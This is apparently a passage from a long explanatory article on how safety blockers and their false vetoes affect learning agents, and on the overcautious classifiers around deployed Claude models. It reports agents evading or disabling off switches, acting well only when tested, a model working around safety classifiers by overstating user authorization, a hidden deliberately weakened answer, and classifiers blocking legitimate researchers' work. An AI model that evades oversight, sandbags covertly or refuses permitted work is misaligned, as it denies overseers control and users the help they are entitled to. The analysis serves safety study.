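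The algorithm keeps a weighted list of policies that the mentor might be following, and reduces the weight of those that disagree with the mentor's answers. Before it acts, it checks whether the mentor has taken the same action in a similar situation. If not, it queries the mentor, which it also does occasionally at random. As the number of steps grows, the share of steps on which it queries the mentor falls to zero, and so does the gap between the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe over all steps and the algorithm's.

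Asking the mentor about an unfamiliar situation avoids the loop described at the start of this section, because it gives the agent data that a veto would not. In the grid example, a mentor who walked along the middle row would show the agent that the gap is safe. If the mentor never crossed the gap, the far side would stay unexplored. The agent's safety guarantee would still hold, because the guarantee is only that the agent will be nearly as safe as its mentor.

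The agent may also need help for a very long time. The bound on the number of questions grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants and slower-growing terms, the bound for a million steps is about 100,000 questions if n is 1 and about 720,000 if n is 10. The algorithm may do better in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee much independence in complicated environments.

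The 2024 result also covers only avoiding catastrophe, not how well the agent does its task. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends it to agents that seek reward in environments where some mistakes are permanent. Plaut and colleagues prove that both the number of questions and the total reward lost can grow more slowly than the number of steps. A trap that reduced the agent's reward at every later step would make the loss grow in proportion to the number of steps, so the agent must become very unlikely to fall into one. Both results require a mentor who already knows how to act safely, and Plaut and colleagues list learning without one as a problem for future work.

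## How vetoes distort what the agent learns

A veto stops a suspect action but, unlike a mentor, doesn't show the agent a good one. The designer has to decide how the agent's learning algorithm turns the veto into a training example. That decision affects whether a false veto teaches the agent to avoid a good action, and whether the agent keeps proposing actions that the blocker blocks.

### Four ways to record a veto

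Many learning algorithms keep an estimate of each action's value. After every step, they take the action, the reward and the next state, and move the estimate for that action part of the way towards the result. After a veto there are two candidate actions: the one the agent proposed and the replacement that the environment received. The designer can:

- credit the result to the proposed action
- credit the result to the replacement action, and leave the estimate for the proposed action alone
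- credit the result to the proposed action and subtract a penalty
- end the episode, so that the agent earns nothing more.

Krasowski and colleagues compare the first three and a combination that turns each veto into two training examples, one penalising the proposed action and one crediting its replacement.

Suppose an agent makes deliveries by one of two safe routes. The reward is 10 for route A and 8 for route B. On a random 30% of trips, the blocker wrongly vetoes A, and the agent stays where it is and gets a reward of 0. For the last row of the table, the agent makes up to five trips a day, and a veto ends the day.

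| Design | Learned value of A | Learned value of B | Route chosen | Average per trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit the proposed action | 7 | 8 | B | 8 |
| Credit the replacement action | 10 | 8 | A | 7 |
| Credit the proposed action, with a penalty of 5 | 5.5 | 8 | B | 8 |
| End the episode | 29.4 (first trip and rest of day) | 40 (first trip and rest of day) | B | 8 |

Crediting the proposed action gives A a value of 0.7 × 10 = 7, so the agent chooses B. B is the better choice as long as the blocker doesn't change. The theorem in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* depends on this kind of crediting because it treats the filter as part of the environment.

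An agent that credits the reward to the replacement action updates its estimate for A only when it actually takes A, which always pays 10. After a veto, it learns that staying put pays 0. Every estimate is correct, but the agent keeps proposing A and averages 7, one point less than B would pay.

The order reverses if the developer fixes the blocker. The agent that still values A at 10 immediately earns 10 per trip. The agent that has learned to value A at 7 keeps taking B until it has explored A often enough to raise its estimate. If it has stopped exploring, it keeps taking B permanently because of the old false vetoes.

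### How penalties magnify false vetoes

With a penalty of 5 per veto, A is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5 = 5.5. The agent was already choosing B, so the penalty changes nothing. But suppose the blocker vetoed A on only 15% of trips. A would then average 8.5 and be the better route. The penalty lowers its learned value to 7.75, so the agent takes B and loses half a point per trip.

In general, for a false-veto rate f and a penalty P, the agent takes A only if 10(1 − f) − fP is greater than 8, which means

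f < 2 / (10 + P).

With no penalty, the agent tolerates a false-veto rate of up to 20%. The limit falls to about 13% with a penalty of 5, and to under 2% with a penalty of 100. A penalty larger than anything the agent can earn, like the one in the 2017 Pong experiment, is safe only if false vetoes are very rare or easy to avoid.

In this example, the penalty does harm because the agent can't predict the vetoes. If the blocker always vetoed the same actions in the same states, the agent could propose the replacement itself and never incur the penalty. The penalty then wouldn't change the best achievable return, although the false vetoes might still lower it.

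Ending the episode works like a penalty equal to everything the agent could still have earned. After a veto on the first trip of the day, the agent loses the payment for that trip and the 32 points available from four more trips on route B. Choosing A for the first trip is therefore worth 0.7 × (10 + 32) = 29.4 points on average, against 40 for B. A false veto on the last trip would lose the agent only that trip's payment, so the effective penalty depends on when the veto happens.

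If the rest of the episode is likely to bring losses, the agent has the opposite incentive and may provoke a veto to escape them. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses a similar problem in training a safety filter by trial and error. It adds rewards so that the filter doesn't learn to end episodes early to avoid future penalties.

### Why designers use penalties anyway

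Penalties often work well in practice. Krasowski and colleagues trained a simulated quadrotor to hover, using five learning algorithms with ten runs each. Agents penalized for proposing unsafe actions earned the highest rewards and triggered the fewest interventions. On average, they also did better than agents trained with no safety check.

Crediting the replacement action helped when the blocker substituted the closest safe action, but hurt when it substituted a random safe one. A random replacement may be an action that the agent would almost never have chosen, and some algorithms are designed to learn only from actions chosen by the agent's current policy. Krasowski and colleagues therefore recommend using penalties where possible, and crediting the replacement only when the algorithm can learn from another policy's actions. They warn that in other tasks a penalty may need careful tuning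 or fail altogether. They didn't vary how many safe actions the blocker vetoed, so their results don't show how well penalties work with an overcautious blocker.

Markgraf and colleagues study a problem they call action aliasing, which penalties can reduce. Suppose a blocker limits a robot to 1.2 metres per second. Proposals of 2 and 3 metres per second both become 1.2, so the agent can't tell which was closer to being acceptable. A penalty that grows with the size of the correction provides that information. But if the limit is lower than it needs to be, the same penalty trains the agent to stay within it.

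### Interruptions and the robot in the rain

The first detailed analysis of this problem, Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents*, concerned people interrupting robots. It describes a robot that can sort boxes in a warehouse for a reward of 0.6 or carry boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside, a person has to shut it down and carry it in, so it earns nothing. Going outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay in and sort boxes, although its designers consider carrying more important.

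Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, despite past interruptions, it learns to act as if nobody will interrupt it again. They treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's own behaviour, so the algorithm records the action actually carried out. Whether this is enough to make the agent safely interruptible depends on how the algorithm values later steps.

In the delivery example, suppose the agent must first choose between a north gate, which leads only to route A, and a south gate, which leads only to route B. The algorithm credits executed actions, so it values A at 10.

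- Q-learning, a standard algorithm, values a gate by the best action available beyond it. It values the north gate at 10 and sends the agent there.
- Sarsa, another standard algorithm, values a gate by the action that actually follows. Beyond the north gate, that action is a replacement worth 0 on 30% of trips. Sarsa therefore values the north gate at 7 and sends the agent south.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. Their simple fix, Safe Sarsa, updates the estimate using an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one the interruption imposed.

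Their proofs require the agent to keep trying every action, so the interruptions can't be completely reliable. Under one schedule that satisfies the Q-learning proof, the agent can still ignore up to 1% of interruptions after 10,000 visits to a state. They extend the result to an idealised agent that learns to act well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. Under their schedule, that agent would still ignore about 7% of interruptions after a million steps. Ignoring some interruptions may be acceptable when the harm is a robot getting wet, but a catastrophe blocker can't let 1% of catastrophic actions through so that the agent learns their value.

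### Which learning objectives ignore overrides

In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) extend this analysis to overrides of any kind. Their modified-action Markov decision process is the standard model of an agent and its environment plus a function that gives the probability of each action being carried out, given the current state and the agent's whole policy. The function can represent a blocker, a damaged motor, or a supervisor who inspects the policy before letting the agent act.

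In the standard model, the usual learning objectives all lead to the same best policy. Langlois and Everitt prove that these objectives can lead to different policies when something overrides the agent's actions.

| What the algorithm optimises | Example | Response to overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward actually received | Evolution strategies, which test many variants of a policy and build on the best | Adapts to all of them |
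| Value of an action if the best available action always follows | Q-learning | Ignores them |
| Value of an action if the agent's own next choice follows | Virtual Sarsa, which works like Safe Sarsa | Ignores them |
| Value of an action given the next action actually carried out | Empirical Sarsa, the ordinary version | Ignores an override of the current action but adapts to later ones |

These results assume that the algorithm observes which action was carried out. If it records the proposed action instead, it treats a simple override as part of the environment, and even Q-learning adapts to it. A designer can therefore change how the agent responds to its blocker by changing which action is recorded in the training data.

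The analysis also corrects an explanation in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which introduced a set of small test environments. That paper attributed the difference between Q-learning and Sarsa to whether an algorithm evaluates the policy it is following (on-policy) or can learn about a different one (off-policy). Virtual Sarsa is on-policy and still ignores overrides, so that distinction doesn't predict whether an algorithm ignores them.

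### Two incentives to avoid the blocker

An agent that adapts to overrides can avoid them in two ways. It can steer towards states where overrides are rarer, for example by hiding from its supervisor or disabling an off switch. Or it can change what it proposes, so that its current action or policy doesn't trigger an override. Langlois and Everitt show that maximising total reward creates both incentives. Empirical Sarsa creates only the incentive to steer towards states with fewer overrides, while Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa create neither.

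Designers often want vetoes to change what the agent proposes, since the simplest way to avoid a veto is to propose something safe. But the Road Runner agent in the 2017 experiment found a position where its blocker failed to detect the danger.

False vetoes strengthen both incentives. Suppose the delivery agent could disable its blocker by making a detour that loses it one point per trip. With no false vetoes, it earns 10 and gains nothing from the detour. With a 30% false-veto rate, it can average at most 8 with the blocker active, but 9 if it disables the blocker. An overcautious blocker can therefore give an agent a reason to disable it even when the agent would gain nothing from dangerous actions.

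Langlois and Everitt tested four algorithms in two environments adapted from *AI Safety Gridworlds*. In the first, an agent walking to a goal had a 50% chance of being stopped unless it pressed a button that disabled its off switch. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy learned to press the button, while Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa did not.

In the second environment, a bottle of whisky lay in the agent's path. Drinking it earned a small reward but replaced 90% of the agent's later actions with random ones. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa learned to drink it, and the other two avoided it. An algorithm that ignores overrides doesn't tamper with the off switch, but for the same reason it doesn't protect the agent's control over its own actions.

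In a third experiment, a supervisor tested the agent in simulation. The agent chose between doing a task in simulation and doing it for real, with a 10% chance of ending up in the other setting. Doing the task properly earned 0 points in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward earned one point more in either setting. If the agent chose to exploit the flaw in simulation, the supervisor aborted its real task, and the agent lost 3 points. The expected rewards below follow from these rules.

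| Policy | Setting chosen | In simulation | In reality | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits the flaw | Tries to exploit it, but the supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits the flaw | Tries to exploit it, but the supervisor aborts | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Does the task properly | Exploits the flaw | 2.7 |
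| Honest policy, for comparison | Reality | Does the task properly | Does the task properly | 1.8 |

Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 runs. The evolution strategy needed far more training than the others and found a policy that behaved well only when tested. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably preferable, even though they earned the least, because they made the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor.

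A developer with an overcautious blocker faces a tradeoff between lost reward and the risk of evasion. An agent that ignores vetoes when it learns has no incentive to evade the blocker, but it never learns to work around false vetoes, so it loses reward every time they recur. An agent that adapts to vetoes loses less reward, but it may adapt either by finding another safe route or by evading the blocker.

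### The lander that stayed off the ground

If an agent's only training signal is a penalty for vetoes, it may avoid vetoes by avoiding the task. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, demonstrated this with Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to land on a pad. A simulated supervisor ended the episode whenever the craft descended too fast near the ground. The agent received −1 for each intervention and 0 otherwise, even for landing.

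An agent trained this way with an earlier method, RLIF, learned to stay away from the ground. Hovering and landing gently both avoid intervention, so both earn a perfect score of 0, and the training signal doesn't favour landing. The supervisor's interventions were reasonable, but they ruled out only one kind of bad behaviour. Pronovost and colleagues found that RLIF did well when the supervisor objected to almost anything worse than the best action, and badly when the supervisor objected only to serious mistakes. A catastrophe blocker is meant to object only to serious mistakes, so its vetoes carry little information about how to do the task.

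Their remedy, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), starts from an existing policy that already has some idea of the task, such as one trained to imitate demonstrations. At each step, the agent pays a cost of

φ + ωD,

where φ is the probability of an intervention, D measures how far the agent's choice of actions has moved from the original policy, and ω is a small weight, usually 0.001 in the lander tests. Because ω is small, avoiding interventions takes priority, and the original policy decides among the behaviours that remain. With RIFT, the agent learned to land.

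How well RIFT works depends on what the original policy contains. Pronovost and colleagues also tried it on a policy trained only to avoid interventions. That policy already landed successfully in nearly half of its attempts, and RIFT hardly improved it.

### What false interventions did to the lander

Pronovost and colleagues then added random false interventions during training. They tested the trained agents without a supervisor, so any drop in success reflects impaired learning rather than vetoes during the test.

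| Chance of a false intervention per episode | Successful landings with RLIF | Successful landings with RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66% | 99% |
| 40% | 58% | 97% |
| 80% | 47% | 92% |
| 95% | 38% | 85% |
| 98% | 43% | 78% |
| 99% | 59% | 61% |

RIFT kept performing well until almost every episode contained a false intervention. The results for RLIF varied too much between runs to show a clear trend.

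Missed interventions did much less harm. When the supervisor failed to react on 99% of the steps that called for an intervention, RIFT still landed successfully 95% of the time. A miss only lowers the average penalty, whereas a false intervention ends the episode before the agent can experience the rest of it, so a lander that is repeatedly stopped halfway down gets little practice at touching down. The two error rates are also on different scales, because misses are counted per step and false interventions per episode. In a 300-step episode, a 99% chance of at least one false intervention corresponds to a rate of only about 1.5% per step.

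Random errors are easier to learn from than consistent ones, because the agent sometimes gets through and can observe what happens next. Pronovost and colleagues tested consistent errors by making the supervisor object to descent speeds that an expert pilot uses. RIFT adapted by approaching more slowly than the expert did, and sometimes circled back for a second attempt. RLIF again avoided the ground. Consistent false vetoes changed how the RIFT agent landed but did not prevent it from landing, in a task where a slower descent was possible.

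Another test isolated the effect of ending the episode. In the main experiments, the training program treated an intervention as a break in the recording and still counted the estimated value of what would have followed. When it instead treated the intervention as a true ending, with no value afterwards, the agent learned to avoid interventions even though the penalty was zero, and its success rate collapsed. A designer who sets no penalty for vetoes may therefore impose a large one by accident if the training program treats each veto as the end of the episode.

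### Chattering

Vetoes can also keep affecting an agent that hasn't learned from them. When a controller keeps choosing actions that would break a limit and the filter keeps blocking them, the movement becomes jerky and inefficient. Engineers call this chattering, and it often happens when a developer adds a filter to an agent that trained without one.

An agent may also keep proposing a vetoed action indefinitely if it trains with the blocker but credits only replacement actions. If the blocker always vetoes the action, the agent never sees its result, so it can't correct an estimate that started out too high. Krasowski and colleagues noticed that repeated unsafe proposals can make matters worse when the blocker substitutes the closest safe action, because each substitution leaves the system at the edge of safety, where fewer safe actions are available at the next step.

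Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, measured chattering in a simulated drone that had to fly a figure of eight. The position limits were 5% smaller than the figure, so a drone that followed the path exactly would keep hitting them. One group of agents trained without the safety filter. The others trained with it, started every episode from a safe position, and received a penalty proportional to the square of each correction. The highest possible return was 250.

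| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Jerkiness with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200 | 222 | 16.4 |
| Filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 213 | 11 | 9.4 |
| Filter, penalty weight 1 | 214 | 31 | 7.5 |
| Filter, penalty weight 10 | 211 | 211 | 3.8 |
| Filter, penalty weight 100 | 202 | 202 | 3.0 |

Training with the filter made the flight smoother at every penalty weight. With a small penalty, the agent came to depend on the filter and flew very badly without it. With the largest, it flew smoothly but lost most of the improvement in return, probably because it kept further from the limits than it needed to. A weight of 10 was a reasonable compromise. However, returns varied by about 14 points within each group, so the differences between the smaller weights may be due to chance. Even the agents with the largest penalty broke the limits when Pizarro Bejarano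 and colleagues removed the filter.

On a real drone, training with the filter raised the return by up to 20%, compared with about 7% in simulation. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues suggest that the filter was more conservative on the real drone, so an agent trained without it was less prepared for its corrections. But most of this gain didn't require training with the filter. An agent trained without it, but with a fixed penalty for breaking the limits, scored 312 on the real drone, compared with 316 for the best agent trained with the filter and 264 for the agent trained with neither.

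## False vetoes in deployed AI systems and how developers reduce them

The lander and the drone lost performance because they trained with a blocker. Companies also put blockers around language models they have already released, where a false veto usually denies a user an answer or interrupts an agent's work. The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

### Screening requests and checking actions

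Some of these blockers are classifiers that read requests and answers and stop those that could help someone build a weapon or carry out a cyberattack. Others check an agent's actions, such as a command that would delete files, using a classifier or a prompt that asks the user for permission.

Checking a deployed agent's actions closely resembles blocking in training. In both, the agent proposes an action, the blocker allows or vetoes it, and the agent carries on. Much of the danger comes from the agent's own mistakes. Agents also occasionally get around these blockers, as the Road Runner agent did. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized.

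Classifiers that screen requests mainly guard against human attackers, which makes false vetoes harder to avoid. Attackers deliberately look for requests the classifier misses, so the developer needs a safety margin for tricks nobody has tried yet. The same request can also be harmless from one person and dangerous from another, and a classifier that receives only the request must treat both people alike. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, which require scientists to grow the pathogen they want to protect against.

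Most of the exploration and learning problems described earlier don't arise in deployed systems, because developers don't normally train a released model on each veto as it happens.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tried to stop people from extracting instructions for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They wrote a "constitution" listing permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and used a language model to generate training examples from it. One classifier checks the user's request, and another scores the answer while the model is writing it and cuts it off if the score passes a threshold.

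The researchers offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of the prototype, a single method of getting past its safeguards that works on nearly all forbidden questions. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none found one. But the prototype was impractical because it also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

To reduce refusals, Sharma and colleagues described harmless content in much more detail, reset the thresholds and added more variety to the training examples. In a test on chemical weapons, the new system blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals in the 5,000 conversations they sampled, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

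The drop from 44% to 0.38% overstates the improvement, because the second system covered only chemical weapons. With the prototype's broader constitution, the improved method wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic, which is still about one twenty-fifth of the prototype's rate. Fewer of the earlier attacks succeeded as well. The classifier had therefore become more accurate, although participants had designed those attacks against the prototype.

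*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that classifies each answer together with the request that led to it. Every exchange first passes through a probe, a classifier that needs very little compute because it reuses calculations the language model has already made. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier that needs more compute, and a weighted combination of the two scores determines whether the system refuses.

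| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Request and answer judged together | 150 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| The same, in two stages | 27.8 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

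Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% reported in 2025. But the older design refused only 0.073% in their own tests, so most of the drop must have come from something other than the new design, such as different thresholds or traffic. The new design's clearest advantage is that it takes less compute to run. It also seems to resist attacks better than the older one, but the last three systems had too few known vulnerabilities to rank them reliably.

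Most of the remaining refusals may still be mistakes. If ten of every million requests are attacks and the system refuses 500, at least 490 of those refusals are mistaken.

### Permission prompts and approval fatigue

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked the user to approve each command or file change. Users accepted 93% of these prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to the later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A prompt about a harmless command is a small false veto, because the agent stops until someone approves it. After enough prompts, people stop paying attention, which is called approval fatigue.

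Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading the prompts. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replace one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it only 13.6% of the time, about 17% when it appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. A classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length.

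The exact size of the gap is doubtful because the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and because Anthropic sells the product that performed better. The decline over a session is still what fatigue would produce, and it fits Axelsson's evidence that operators stop trusting an alarm that is usually false.

False vetoes can make a system less safe as well as slower, because too many prompts lead people to remove the blocker. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off, and that about half of active command-line users had written rules to approve some commands automatically.

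Human review works better when people have fewer and more meaningful decisions to make. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with. In the study, having people review every command after the classifier would have added little protection, because the testers caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed.

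### Two-stage checking in auto mode

Auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a classifier. Actions that only read files, or that edit files inside the current project, go ahead without a check. For everything else, the classifier receives the user's messages and the proposed action, but not the agent's explanations, because these could make a dangerous action look justified.

The classifier works in two stages. A fast stage gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, a slower stage reasons about the case before deciding. Anthropic measured false vetoes on 10,000 actions from its employees' sessions and misses on 52 dangerous actions that agents had really attempted:

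| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The slower stage removed about 95% of the false vetoes but also released about 11% of the dangerous actions that the fast stage had caught. It can't catch dangerous actions that the fast stage missed, so adding it can only increase misses. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, the slower stage prevents about 7,800 false vetoes for each additional miss. That is worthwhile if a miss means an hour spent restoring files, but not if it means a catastrophe a million times worse than a false veto.

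The test included only 52 dangerous actions, so the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" some work hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the work's history.

Error rates also depend heavily on the test. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarizes an outside experiment with 128 scenarios that varied how clear the instructions were and how much damage a mistake could do. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went beyond the user's authority and blocked 19.8% of the acceptable ones. Some of the missed actions never reached the classifier, but the miss rate was still 70.3% among those that should have reached it. A classifier has the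 most trouble judging consent when instructions are ambiguous, so these figures are probably much worse than a typical user would see.

Developers can also reduce misses by giving a classifier better information, besides moving its threshold. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked auto mode with synthetic examples. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public. The miss rate across all of Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic doesn't report how these changes affected false vetoes.

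A false veto in auto mode usually does little harm because it doesn't end the task. The agent receives the reason for the veto and an instruction to find a safer approach. If each veto ended the session, even a false-veto rate of 0.4% would stop about 87% of tasks with 500 harmless actions, assuming independent errors.

After the classifier vetoes three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code prompts the user to take over. People therefore review only the sessions with repeated vetoes. When the agent runs unattended, the program stops after the same number of vetoes.

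### The launch of Claude Fable 5

In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected cyberdefenders and infrastructure companies, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On June 9, Anthropic released a successor to the same group as Claude Mythos 5 and to the public, with stricter safeguards, as Claude Fable 5.

If Fable 5's classifiers flag a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user gets a notice. The classifiers cover cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model by training another on its answers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says the company tuned the classifiers conservatively to release the model quickly, and that they triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic's head of product management told Fortune (2026) that the company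 knew the classifiers would block some harmless requests at first.

The 5% figure isn't a false-veto rate. It includes correct vetoes, and it counts sessions, which may contain one request or hundreds.

Another safeguard made Fable 5 give a deliberately weaker answer, without telling the user, if a request seemed aimed at developing a competing frontier language model. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic (quoted in Willison, 2026). Researchers objected that they could no longer trust their results (Understanding AI, *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*). Anthropic gave way the day after the launch and said it would openly send these requests to Opus 4.8 instead.

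Making the hidden safeguard visible would increase false vetoes, according to LeoDex's *Anthropic Reverses Secret Claude Safeguard After AI Community Backlash*. This is probably because evaders can see when they have been blocked and try a different wording, so the classifier has to cover more similar requests. But users can report a false veto only if they know about it. The hidden version might have made fewer errors, but nobody outside Anthropic could have checked.

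### The new classifier in July

On June 12, the US government placed export controls on both models after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic couldn't immediately verify its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocked the bypass in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often, though the company didn't publish by how much.

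According to the same page, many of Fable 5's false vetoes were intentional. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless, and calls these requests the safety margin. It made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Under the expected-cost rule, a larger margin is the right choice when a miss could be disastrous.

The margin also gives some protection against bypasses, since an attacker who gets slightly past the classifier may reach only harmless material. Anthropic says this happened in June, and that several less capable models could reproduce Fable 5's results. If so, the extra false vetoes on coding requests prevented little direct harm.

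### Better classifier or looser rule?

Starting in August, Anthropic announced large reductions in vetoes. A developer can reduce vetoes by making the classifier more accurate, narrowing the rule about what to block, or raising the threshold for blocking. The total number of vetoes isn't enough to tell which of these changes the developer made. In the invented example below, each change halves the vetoes on the same set of requests, 10 of which are clearly harmful.

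| Requests blocked | Old classifier | More accurate classifier | Narrower rule | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly harmful | 9 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Dual-use (could help or harm) | 391 | 391 | 0 | 194 |
| Harmless | 600 | 100 | 491 | 300 |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 500 |

To show whether a new classifier is more accurate or just applies a looser rule, a developer would have to run the old and new classifiers on the same labelled requests, including attempted bypasses, and publish all the results. The labels would need to stay fixed, because if the developer relabels dual-use requests as acceptable, the old classifier's vetoes of them become false vetoes and a looser rule looks like greater accuracy.

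In August, Anthropic reported that biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model had dropped by about 85%. At launch, the company had intentionally blocked almost all biology questions. It then rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model. The drop seems to come from both a narrower rule and a more accurate classifier. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use requests, but it doesn't give a miss rate for either version.

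In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reported about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards in Claude Code. Part of the reduction came from a rule change that let users search for software vulnerabilities, though not write programs to exploit them. The announcement also calls the change 60% fewer false positives, which is a different quantity. It describes August's 85% as a drop in vetoes of harmless elementary biology and medical questions, but the August page counted all biology-related fallbacks.

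Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that blocked requests fell by 55% in early tests of Fable 5.2, the November version. Anthropic considers the new safeguards as strong as the previous model's. If "as strong" means that the new classifier catches the same share of the same attacks, it is more accurate than the old one. The 55% drop alone would fit any of the last three columns in the table.

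These claims are hard for outsiders to check. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, which tested how often the classifier blocked harmless exam questions, states that its results describe the classifier only at the time of testing, because Anthropic can retune it at any time without changing the model.

### What legitimate users lost

Even when the average is below 5%, some users can be blocked almost every time. *It blocked us at 'hello'* reports the case of Mike Famulare, who models infectious diseases at an institute within the Gates Foundation. In Claude Code, Fable 5 switched to the weaker model on the first turn of nearly every session on his account, including one where his only message was "hello!". The classifier was probably reacting to something about his setup, so its errors were not independent.

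Other vetoes occurred because the rule was broad. According to Understanding AI, the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade the day after launch, but not two days later. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) notes that users also reported safeguards stopping some sessions mid-task.

Independent testers couldn't fully evaluate the model either. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that fallback rates varied widely between tests and reached 100% on ProgramBench. After the model returned in July, some users thought Anthropic had made the model itself worse. paddo (2026) recalls in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that an outside test traced the difference to a classifier that was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

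The best estimate of lost performance comes from Anthropic's own results for version 5.1. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of programming tasks, the model scored 60.9% as Mythos and 55.8% as Fable. Mythos and Fable are the same model, so apart from random variation, the safeguards account for the 5.1-point difference. According to paddo, the tasks involved no cybersecurity work. If that is right, the whole difference is due to overcaution.

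The rule itself hinders security teams, as do the classifier's errors. Even after the September change, Fable 5.1 redirected requests for penetration testing, in which companies pay specialists to attack their own systems, and for scanning compiled programs for flaws. CyberScoop noted at launch that the restrictions could hinder legitimate requests along with malicious ones. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* describes the safeguards as a control that security teams depend on but don't operate. A team responding to a break-in has to study the attacker's code, so a classifier could move the team to a weaker model during the response, and the team couldn't override the decision.

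Many who describe these costs have a commercial interest. Forrester sells advice to security departments, and security companies want access to the strongest models for their own products. Anthropic, by contrast, has an interest in presenting its false vetoes as rare and declining. Famulare's report is more persuasive than most because he had no obvious product to sell and described a test that others could repeat.

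### Falling back to a weaker model

Sending a blocked request to a weaker model reduces B, the value lost to each false veto. If Opus 4.8's answer is worth 80% as much to the user as Fable 5's, a false veto loses only a fifth of the value that a refusal would. When the harm C is very large, the best threshold is roughly proportional to B, so it also falls to about a fifth of its previous level. A developer with a good fallback can therefore reasonably make more false vetoes. This probably explains part of Anthropic's willingness to block nearly all of biology at launch.

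Sending blocked requests to a weaker model helps least on the tasks where users most need the stronger one. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks, because the classifiers send those tasks to Opus 4.8. A security researcher whose request is falsely vetoed therefore loses Fable 5's entire advantage over Opus 4.8.

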